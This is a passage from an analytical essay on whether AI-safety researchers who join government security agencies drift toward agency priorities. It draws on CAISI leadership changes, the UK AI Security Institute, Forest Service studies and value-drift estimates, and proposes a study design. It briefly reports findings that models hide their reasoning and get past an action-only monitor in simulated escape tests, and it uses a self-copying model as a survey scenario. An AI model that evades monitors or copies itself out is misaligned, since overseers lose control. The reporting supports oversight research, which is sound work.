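A tester's assignments could later change her views. Carol Cohn lost sight of her own questions after months of discussing other people's, and a tester who spends every week measuring how far China is behind could do the same. But the assignments alone don't show that her views have changed, and nobody has looked for such a change at CAISI.

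### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he was out of the job within days.

The accounts differ on why. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reports the department's account that it picked the scientist Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also says the administration pushed him out after four days over those ties.

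Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. If the Post is right, the White House objected to Burns's former employer and not to anything he had said about AI risk. The two are hard to separate completely, because the quarrel with Anthropic was about limits on what the military could do with AI. Burns seems to have lost his job because of his connection to Anthropic, but Mitchell notes a report that the NSA was using the company's newest model at the time.

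Burns's case is evidence that the plan can also fail because the recruit never gets the chance to restrain anyone. Four days was too short for him to come to think like his agency, since even the Marine Corps needed about three weeks to make its recruits noticeably fonder of it.

### Is exclusion now likelier than absorption?

Directors have left quickly whether or not they had ties to AI safety. Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* quotes a Commerce official who said the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary. Elsewhere, the administration has cut the staff of the civilian cybersecurity agency by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. Few of those people can have joined over AI risk. A safety-motivated recruit could lose her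 job in a purge unrelated to her opinions.

News coverage makes it look more common for these people to be excluded than to come to think like the agency, because a dismissal is more newsworthy than a gradual change of mind. Comparing the two would require knowing how often each happens.

Suppose 100 safety-motivated recruits enter government, and the administration removes 10% of those remaining each year. After five years, about 41 have been removed. If 30% of the other 59 have come to think like their agency by then, that makes 18 people, so more than twice as many have been removed. If the administration removes only 3% a year, about 14 are removed and 26 come to think like their agency. The two groups are the same size when the removal rate is about 5% a year. Nobody knows the real removal rate, or whether 30% is close to right.

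Whether these people are excluded or come to think like the agency probably depends on the job. The White House pays attention to who directs CAISI, so someone who takes a post like that after working for a company the president's staff distrust has more reason to worry about being excluded. A junior tester at the NSA attracts less attention. She has also passed a long investigation that probably would have found her old employer, and she is more likely to stay long enough for her views to change.

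Removals can also encourage absorption among the people who stay. A tester who sees a director lose his job over a former employer may stop having lunch with her former colleagues, or leave their research out of her memos. She would be hiding her views to keep her job, much as the Vietnam doubters hid theirs to keep their influence. Other researchers from Anthropic may decide not to apply, which would make the center's staff more like those of the security agencies even if nobody's views changed.

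### The charge about effective altruists and China

The best-known accusation about individuals appeared in the socialist magazine Jacobin in 2024. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* claimed that think tanks linked to effective altruism had easy access to President Biden's White House and used it to promote a hawkish policy on China, presenting AI as a new arms race. Its main example was the administration's October 2022 ban on exporting advanced computer chips to China, which it said showed every sign of having been guided by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, funded CSET, and several people from CSET had taken senior posts in the White House.

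Ruth's friends fear that an agency has changed her. Jacobin's complaint is almost the reverse, that outsiders changed the government. Both could have happened, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

To support its charge, Jacobin says the White House officials had spoken and written extensively, as members and alumni of CSET, about using export rules to slow China's progress in AI. To the extent that they did so before taking office, selection seems to explain their hawkishness.

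They could still have drifted earlier. CSET studies technology for security officials, and its staff might have picked up those officials' outlook, just as some future cadets adapt to the army before they reach West Point. Checking this would require comparing what they wrote before they joined CSET with what they wrote there. It is also unclear how many of them joined because of concerns about AI safety. A foundation's grant to a think tank doesn't mean that all its staff are effective altruists, and an official who had always worked on China would have no earlier concern about AI to drift from.

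People who fear uncontrolled AI can reach hawkish conclusions without working for an agency. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays forecast a government AGI project, worries about losing control of AGI and also insists that the United States must stay ahead of China. He came to that view as an AI company researcher and investor.

### Believed, learned or adopted to be heard

Supporters of the chip ban can defend it on safety grounds. If only a few companies in one country can train the most powerful systems, they may have time to be careful, and a government that wanted to slow them down would have fewer companies to deal with. Supporters can also argue that export controls don't prevent talks with China on shared dangers, and that Washington had plenty of other reasons to be hawkish. Neither Lutnick nor Budd is thought to be an effective altruist, yet both want the government to measure American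 AI against China's.

Critics answer that the ban gives Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips and to use the ones they have more efficiently. It could also leave the two countries with fewer ties on which to build an agreement. If so, a policy meant to gain time for safety might shorten the time available.

Officials with different motives could sign the same memo supporting the ban, so their arguments for it aren't enough to establish why any one of them favors it. One might want to slow dangerous AI, another might want an American lead, and a third might care only about slowing AI but talk about China because that is what her colleagues listen to.

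Asking about a different policy could distinguish some of them. Suppose China offered to limit the size of both countries' AI systems in a way inspectors could verify. Someone who supports the ban to slow dangerous AI should be willing to trade it for that limit, while someone who wants an American lead should refuse. An official who talks about China only to get a hearing should accept the trade in private, and her old emails to friends should sound different from her memos. If an official refuses the trade but would have accepted it when she joined, her priorities have changed, and her friends can ask what evidence changed them.

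AI safety writers are also arguing about this when they debate whether to make their case in terms of national security. Those in favor can point to the June memorandum. Generals want weapons that obey orders, so someone who wants AI to stay under human control can offer them something they already value. A 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defense think tank, argued for work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) inside the defense establishment.

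Opponents reply that calling AI a security threat can help make it one, because officials who treat every advance as a move in a contest will speed up their own programs, and their rivals will notice. Some writers want governments to treat only particular dangers as security matters, such as the release of a model that could help make a biological weapon.

Ordinary wording can also mislead. "China is trying to keep its access to chips" might cover a smuggler, a company buying chips just below the legal limit and a ministry paying for a factory. These three don't share a plan, and an American company may care far more about whether its American competitor gets the chips. Others in the field defend the shorthand because a company's home government taxes and regulates it and could one day take it over, so it matters which country the company is in. A recruit could use the shorthand in every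 meeting and still know what it leaves out, but Cohn's experience is a reason not to assume she always will.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have used the supposed race with China, and speculation about human extinction, to get military AI adopted under weaker safety standards than other dangerous technology has to meet. Both are at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

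They contrast this with the views of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and later worked on nuclear power. He proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 per million people each year, the level of risk he thought people accept in everyday life. He also thought that experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let others decide which are acceptable. Starr worked during a nuclear arms race and thought President Truman had been right to use the bomb, but he didn't treat the race as a reason to drop fixed limits.

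Their argument suggests how Ruth could come to accept a dangerous system without any change in her values. Suppose she believes that falling behind China would raise the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that is eight million deaths on average. If a hastily tested military system might kill 1,000 people by mistake but would help the United States keep its lead, she may think the risk is worth taking. Her conclusion depends on the 0.1 figure, which she can't measure and which her colleagues have reasons to estimate on the high side. A fixed limit like Starr's would stop her from giving up safety because of a guess.

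The paper is much weaker as evidence that recruits have drifted. It examines the public positions of companies and organizations, and companies may take those positions to win contracts. It also treats AI safety as a single camp, although many people in the field oppose racing China and some have spent years arguing with those who don't.

### Britain changed the name and kept the subject

On February 14, 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, almost four months before Lutnick announced the American change. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* promised a closer partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory and a new team on criminal uses of AI. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change",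 and its chair said it had focused on security from the start.

In the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, critics at the AI Now Institute nonetheless saw the defense partnership as a sign that the government was turning its attention to military and intelligence uses of advanced AI.

In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore this. The institute has kept working on the problem, which Ruth would have recognized from her nonprofit. In December 2026 it reported that the leading AI models were becoming harder to oversee. They increasingly solved hard problems without showing their reasoning, and when researchers told models to break out of a simulated enclosure, recent models more often got past a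 monitor that could see only their actions.

The institute is almost as imperfect a match for Ruth's agency as CAISSI is, because it belongs to Britain's science and technology department and can publish. Its staff may also have changed their minds about other things. But the institute is good evidence that a body can drop "safety" from its name, work closely with defense scientists and still warn the public about uncontrolled AI almost two years later. Both governments renamed their offices in much the same way, but only the American government then told its testers to pause their reports. This suggests that an office's name matters less than what ministers and presidents permit.

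### A study that would settle it

Researchers would have to start with applicants. They could work with a fellowship that places AI researchers in government security jobs and has more good candidates than places. Everyone on the shortlist would fill in a questionnaire before the fellowship chose among equally qualified people by lottery. Those who lost the lottery would be the comparison group. As in the Argentine studies, winners who never served would still count as winners, in this case people who failed to get a clearance. Winners who lost their jobs in the first week would count too.

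Researchers should ask the first questions before the wait for a clearance begins, because people may start adapting to the job while they wait. They could repeat the questions on the first day of work, after one, two and five years, and a year or two after people leave. The people who lost the draw would answer on the same dates. Most would be working at companies, universities or nonprofits, which have their own outlooks, so researchers should record where they went.

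A survey could measure adversary focus by describing the same incident to everyone and changing only the country. This would work better than asking people to rank AI dangers, because recruits can guess which rankings look bad. For example, participants could read about a model that copies itself to an outside server during a test. Half of them, chosen at random, would read that an American company built it, and the other half that a Chinese company did. All would rate the danger from 0 to 100. Suppose recruits rate the Chinese case 5 points higher at the start and 20 points higher two years later, while the gap among those who lost the draw grows from 5 to 8. The recruits' gap would have grown by 15 points and the other group's by 3, so the job would have added about 12 points of adversary focus.

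Researchers would still need to find out whether those 12 points came from learning. They couldn't read the recruits' files, but they could ask both groups to forecast events that will become public, such as whether a government will announce the theft of a major AI model within a year. If secret reports have taught the recruits something, their forecasts should be more accurate than the other group's. Suppose that on these questions the recruits give an average chance of 60%, the others give 40%, and the events happen 45% of the time. The recruits would be more alarmed and less accurate, which would point to drift. Everyone should also write down at the start what evidence would change their ranking of the dangers, so that researchers can apply the entry test using each person's original standards.

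To detect people who have kept their views but stopped objecting, the researchers should also ask participants how often they opposed a decision in the past year and whether that changed anything, without asking what the decision was. Colleagues could answer the same questions about each participant.

| What the study might find | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Applicants already differ from other AI safety researchers | Selection |
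| Winners and losers of the draw change by the same amount | Public events, such as the encryption news |
| Winners change more and forecast better | Learning |
| Winners change more and forecast no better | Drift |
| Winners keep their views but stop objecting | Accommodation |
| Current staff differ from those who joined, but no individual has changed | Attrition or removal |

The hardest part is recruiting enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Argentina, 0.38 standard deviations, the study would need about 109 people in each group. To detect an effect of 0.11, like the German one, it would need about 1,300 in each. If people's first answers predict their later ones well, adjusting for the first answers could roughly halve both numbers. A few years of fellowships might supply enough people to detect a large effect, but probably not a small one.

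Agencies would also have to agree. They might worry that a foreign intelligence service could use the answers to find unhappy employees, and people working under cover couldn't take part. A research center whose staff hold clearances could keep the names and release only averages. Even without a lottery or an agency's permission, a fellowship could ask its next group of applicants for their views now and store the answers, because nobody can collect those first answers later.

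## What protects a recruit, and how much should the risk count?

Someone deciding this year whether to join an intelligence agency can't wait for a study that hasn't begun. People worried about drift have suggested precautions she could take, but nobody has tested them on recruits who join to reduce AI risk, and at least one could make her think more like the agency.

### A fixed term and a job to return to

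A fixed term limits how long the agency has to change a recruit, and she leaves when it ends unless she decides to stay. Frances, the AI researcher on a two-year loan from her university, would have to justify renewing her contract. Ruth has a permanent job, so she would have to justify leaving, and she can put that off for as long as she likes.

Some evidence suggests that length of service matters. Brown and Harris (1992), in *The United States Forest Service*, cite a 1970 study of the agency, which manages America's national forests. The longer employees had worked there, the closer their outlook was to the agency's, and time in the job made more difference than promotion. Some of this could be because employees who disagreed with the agency were more likely to leave.

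A recruit who serves a short term may leave before anyone listens to her. 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step toward influencing AI policy, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. Frances could have some influence in two years because she arrived as an expert. Colin, the 23-year-old trainee, would spend most of a two-year term learning to write reports.

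A recruit with savings and a job to return to can object or resign more easily, as Meselson could with his post at Harvard. But these protections don't determine where she goes next. People often move between government and its contractors, according to 80,000 Hours, and a contractor would probably pay Ruth well for her clearance while keeping her among people with the agency's outlook. Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, argued that keeping options open helps people whose aims are stable, but makes it easier for people whose aims are fading to slip into other work. By that reasoning, a promise from her old nonprofit to take her back would protect Ruth better than savings would. But she couldn't publish or describe her recent work, so she might have to return at a lower level.

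### Rotation between posts

The best-known study of rotation, Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960), gives a reason to doubt that moving a recruit every couple of years would stop her from absorbing any one office's outlook. Kaufman studied five rangers in different parts of the United States who worked far from their superiors and dealt every day with local people, including companies that wanted to exploit the forests. Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector* explains that rangers risked "going native" and putting local wishes ahead of the Forest Service's. To prevent this, the Service moved them regularly and required detailed journals, which made it harder to depart from the official manual unnoticed.

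Rotation therefore protected the agency from the influence of the rangers' neighbors, because a ranger left his local friends each time he moved but still worked for the same employer. If Ruth moved from office to office within her agency, she would likewise keep losing the colleagues who had come to trust her judgement, and only the agency's view of the world would stay the same.

Brown and Harris describe a 1981 survey in which rangers largely agreed with the industries that used the forests and strongly disagreed with environmental groups. The researchers who analyzed it attributed this to regular transfers, hiring mainly from one profession, and promoting from within. They saw little chance of dissent developing inside the agency.

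They were soon proved wrong. Brown and Harris repeated some of the questions in 1990, using a scale from 1 (favorable) to 5 (unfavorable). The rangers' average answer on producing more wood had moved from 2.35 to 3.91, from support to opposition. The rangers surveyed in 1990 had served 20.5 years on average, compared with 18.6 in the earlier survey, so an influx of new employees can't explain the change. Either long-serving rangers changed their minds or the Service began promoting people with different views. Between the surveys, the environmental movement had grown stronger and a court had required the Service to diversify its workforce.

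We also don't know how much of the rangers' original unity came from rotation. In *Questioning Kaufman*, Fleischman (2017) compared the Forest Service of Kaufman's day with today's Forest Service and with India's forest departments, and attributed the differences in structure and results to the political coalitions around them. Kaufman replied in *Let's Look Again* that he hadn't ignored politics, and that he had warned so much agreement might make the Service slow to adapt.

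For a safety-motivated recruit, moving in and out of the agency would make more sense than moving around inside it. She might spend two years there, two at a university and then two more at the agency. But she would lose access to secret work each time she left, and might wait months to get it back.

### Allies and appointed critics

Ruth might also find it easier to keep her aim if she joined with others who shared it. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that a single dissenter frees others to think, even if the dissenter is wrong. She also says that juries reach the verdict favored by the first-ballot majority almost 90% of the time. Some of those majorities were presumably right about the evidence, so the figure doesn't measure social pressure alone.

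Nemeth also tested whether a group can get the same benefit by appointing a critic. She describes her first experiment in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). People sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. All of them favored less than $150,000. The researchers had scripted the messages so that each participant saw two others agree with their view. In some groups the fourth member agreed too. In others the fourth member argued for a large award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had supposedly asked for a devil's advocate, with the same arguments in both cases.

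Afterward the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons for the view they already held.

In the second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups discussed a management problem and then suggested solutions. This time some participants knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing, but it made no difference. Only dissenters whom nobody had appointed led people to think of more solutions and more creative ones.

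Timothy Edgar, whose job was to raise objections, mostly kept his original outlook. A post like his may help Ruth keep her own views, but it may also make her colleagues less likely to think about them. George Ball sincerely opposed the Vietnam War, but his colleagues made him their in-house devil's advocate, and in Nemeth's experiment that label was enough to cancel the benefit of a sincere argument.

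An appointed critic can still be better than none. Roberto (2012) reports an experiment in which groups with an assigned devil's advocate did much better at solving a mystery than groups without one. Appointed critics may help more with a mystery than with a question of judgement, because persistent questioning can bring out clues that members have kept to themselves. All three experiments measured what happened to the listeners during one task, and none tested whether an ally helps a dissenter keep her own view for five years.

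One example of allies comes from the Forest Service, where employees who wanted to reform it founded an association for environmental ethics in 1989. David Iverson, a founding board member, retired in 2007 after 29 years at the Service. A decade later, in *Kaufman's Paradox* (Iverson, 2017), he was still criticizing the agency's isolation from the society around it. He clearly hadn't come to think like the agency, but he may have helped found the association because he was already independent.

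Secrecy rules weaken this safeguard less than most because Ruth's allies would also have clearances. Compartment rules could still stop them from discussing a particular project. But colleagues might dismiss a group of recruits as a faction. The recruits could also persuade one another of the agency's view, since each would find it easier to accept once a trusted friend had.

### Friends who watch for change

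Some effective altruists have debated whether friends outside an organization can prevent capture. They were discussing AI companies, where safety researchers also work among people with other priorities. One of them had earlier looked into placing people who cared about wild animals in American environmental agencies, but decided against it after some interviews and historical research. This person predicted that at most one in ten safety researchers who joined an AI company would keep their purpose and act on it when it mattered. The rest would give the company their talent and make their friends less willing to oppose it.

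Another participant suggested that recruits ask friends to monitor them and hold an intervention if necessary, and thought that the researcher and friends could influence each other. The first participant replied that a small community of nonprofits and individuals faced the most valuable companies in the world.

Neither of them had data. The second believed that well over a tenth of the people who took high-paying jobs in order to donate had kept their values, but admitted that this was only an impression. It is also easier to keep such values at a bank, which doesn't care what employees do with their salaries, than at an agency that cares whether Ruth supports its AI program.

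Friends don't need a security clearance to notice that Ruth has become scornful. But they are a much weaker safeguard when they have to judge whether evidence changed her mind, because that evidence may be secret.

Nemeth didn't study friends, but her experiments suggest that if Ruth appoints a friend to criticize her, she may treat the criticism as part of the arrangement and defend herself more firmly. She might learn more from regular dinners with someone who has always thought taking the job was a mistake.

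Friends who watch a recruit for signs of change can also help cause it. One of Savoie's readers wrote that after she had a baby, other effective altruists kept assuming she no longer cared about having an impact. People in the movement often shared opportunities informally, so someone they assumed had stopped caring was less likely to hear about them, and could stop caring as a result. Ruth's friends could push her toward the agency's views in the same way if they decided in her second year that she already held them.

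Marisa Jurczyk, who interviewed committed effective altruists, advises them not to spend time only with one another, because they could fall into groupthink. She suggests having friends who are trying to do good in other ways. A friend who is a nurse or a schoolteacher might be better than another AI researcher at judging whether Ruth has become callous.

### Should the earlier self have the last word?

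Before she joins, Ruth could write down how she ranks the dangers from AI, what evidence would change that ranking and what would make her leave. This takes an afternoon and protects her against misremembering what she used to think. She can give a copy to a friend, because she hasn't yet learned any secrets. Once she has a clearance, though, she may need official approval to show anyone a revised version.

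Ruth could also write the case against her current view each year. Schlitz's interview with Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, where staff who have decided to buy a stock must spend several days writing about why the decision is wrong, then answer questions about what they wrote. Nemeth thinks this is about as close to real dissent as a group can get without a dissenter, though she gives no figures on whether it improves the firm's decisions. Ruth could do the same inside the agency, where she could use secret evidence and a cleared colleague could question her.

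A written record only informs Ruth's later self, who can ignore it. Savoie recommended stronger devices, such as putting money into a fund that the donor can give only to charities. The young Russian in Derek Parfit's example used the same method when he signed away his future estates and had his wife promise never to give them back. Ruth could promise to resign after five years unless two old friends agreed that she should stay.

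The Russian expected his ideals to fade, but nothing in the story suggests that he expected to learn anything about the peasants. Ruth is joining the agency partly because she expects to learn things there. The forum entry *Value drift* acknowledges that people may grow wiser with time, although many would be horrified to meet a future self with opposite politics. If Ruth had promised to resign as soon as she ranked theft above loss of control, one accurate report about a foreign service might have forced her to leave.

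Simon Beck's criticism of Parfit also applies to the two friends who hold Ruth's promise. Beck points out that if twenty years can turn the Russian into a new self, they can do the same to his wife, who would then no longer be bound by her promise. Ruth's friends will have changed too. One might by then work for an AI company that sells to the government, and the other might have come to hate the government for reasons unrelated to AI. They would judge her by their new standards, without access to her files.

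So it seems wiser for Ruth to commit to a procedure than to an opinion. She could promise to spend six months back at the nonprofit after every five years at the agency, and to decide only then whether to return. Those months would give her a version of the exit test, and she could still change her mind, though she would have to do it away from the agency. She could also commit to never using the methods on her list, since she is unlikely to learn anything that would justify, say, misleading a safety board.

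### How often do committed people drop out?

The only counts of how often people like Ruth give up come from effective altruism, and they are old and informal. Savoie tallied 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement and stayed in touch with. Of the 16 who gave roughly half of their money or effort, 9 were still giving that much after five years. Of the 22 who gave roughly a tenth, 8 were still giving that much. That works out to losing about 11% of the first group and 18% of the second each year.

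Savoie's tally may understate the losses, because he suspected that he had stayed friends with the more dedicated people. It may also overstate them, because he counted anyone who fell from a half to a tenth as having drifted. He later estimated that about three-quarters of those who left the first group had fallen only that far. A reader objected that people who move to a new city and do less may care just as much as before. Another reader looked up the 17 people who had started one of the movement's main organizations in 2011 and judged that about three-quarters were still highly dedicated six and a half years later.

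Todd (2020), in *Review of 'value drift' estimates, and several new estimates*, collected counts like these but warned against comparing them directly, because some groups were much more involved than others. Of 69 people at a 2014 retreat, about 10 had dropped out six years later, but only one of the 24 speakers had. Todd guessed that about 10% of the most engaged and best-connected members would drop out or become less involved over five years, compared with 40% of people who had pledged to donate but had little other contact with the movement.

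Jurczyk's eighteen interviews also suggest that contact with other members matters. Three people said they had drifted. One blamed conflict with other members, another blamed burnout, and the third blamed both burnout and moving away from a city with an active group. All three had taken jobs to earn money to donate, but none blamed the job.

Neither of Todd's guesses fits Ruth well, because she was committed when she joined, like the retreat's speakers, but has lost much of her contact with the field. A change of priorities like hers also wouldn't show up in the counts. According to both posts, the movement had not yet been through a major scandal. It went through one in 2022, when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by one of its largest donors, collapsed.

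### When does staying stop being worth it?

The numbers in this calculation are invented, only to show which assumptions matter most. Suppose Ruth does 1 unit of good a year while she keeps her aim and 0.5 units of harm a year after she drifts. She drifts with probability h each year and never drifts back. The chance that she still has her aim after t years is q = (1 − h)^t. Her expected contribution for the year is q − 0.5 × (1 − q), or 1.5q − 0.5, which falls to zero when q is one-third. That takes ln(3) ÷ −ln(1 − h) years, which is about 10 years if h is 10% and about 5 if h is 20%.

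Her friends can use the same arithmetic to decide when to hold her to a promise to leave. If she wants to break it and they think the chance that she has drifted is below two-thirds, she does more good on average by staying than by leaving to do nothing.

But she would probably do something useful if she left. Suppose she could do 0.5 units of good a year at her old nonprofit. Her friends should then hold her to the promise if the chance that she has drifted is above one-third. She might also do no harm after drifting, if she only did what the ordinary hire would have done in her place. Her expected contribution would then never fall below zero, and the main loss from drift would be the career she gave up. The table shows how long it takes for the agency job to become worse than each alternative.

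| Yearly chance of drift | Worse than doing nothing, if drift does harm | Worse than the nonprofit, if drift does harm | Worse than the nonprofit, if drift does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 years | 8 years | 14 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| 20% | 5 years | 2 years | 3 years |

The last two columns assume that Ruth would never lose her aim if she worked at the nonprofit, which Savoie's tally makes doubtful. If she had a 5% chance of losing it there each year, the 7 years in the middle row would become about 13.

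The yearly chance of drift may not be constant, either. If most people who drift do so early, Ruth might face a 20% chance in each of her first three years and 2% a year after that. Her expected contribution would then stay above zero for about 24 years. If she still aimed to reduce AI risk after three years, she would have good reason to stay.

Late drift does more harm if influence grows with seniority. Suppose the chance of drift is 10% a year, and both the good and the harm Ruth can do grow in proportion to her time in the job. Her expected yearly contribution still reaches zero after about 10 years, because the good and the harm grow at the same rate. Her expected total is about 18 units of good over the first ten years, but about −10 over twenty, because the expected net harm in the second decade is greater than the good in the first. A two-year detail like Frances's avoids that later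 harm, but it yields fewer than 3 units.

80,000 Hours seems to worry less about drift than about how much harm a recruit could do in the job. In its 2026 advice, it sees "significant potential for harm" at the Defense Department, which is partly why it has recommended few jobs there. It gives no similar warning about the intelligence agencies, which it lists among the places that matter for AI policy, although the NSA is part of the Defense Department. A recruit whose aims never changed could still cause the harms it describes, such as tying AI safety to one political camp or holding back useful technology. It advises people to rule out, if they can, any course of action that might do great damage.

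The calculation partly supports that emphasis. At a 10% chance of drift, Ruth's expected contribution would reach zero in about 4 years if she did 2 units of harm a year after drifting instead of 0.5. Raising the chance of drift to about 25% and leaving the harm at 0.5 would have the same effect. Before she joins, Ruth can find out what the job would let her do, but not how likely she is to drift. If she tests models and drifts, her reports may become milder, but other testers may still catch what she leaves out. If she has the final say on which systems the agency deploys, there may be nobody after her to catch a mistake.
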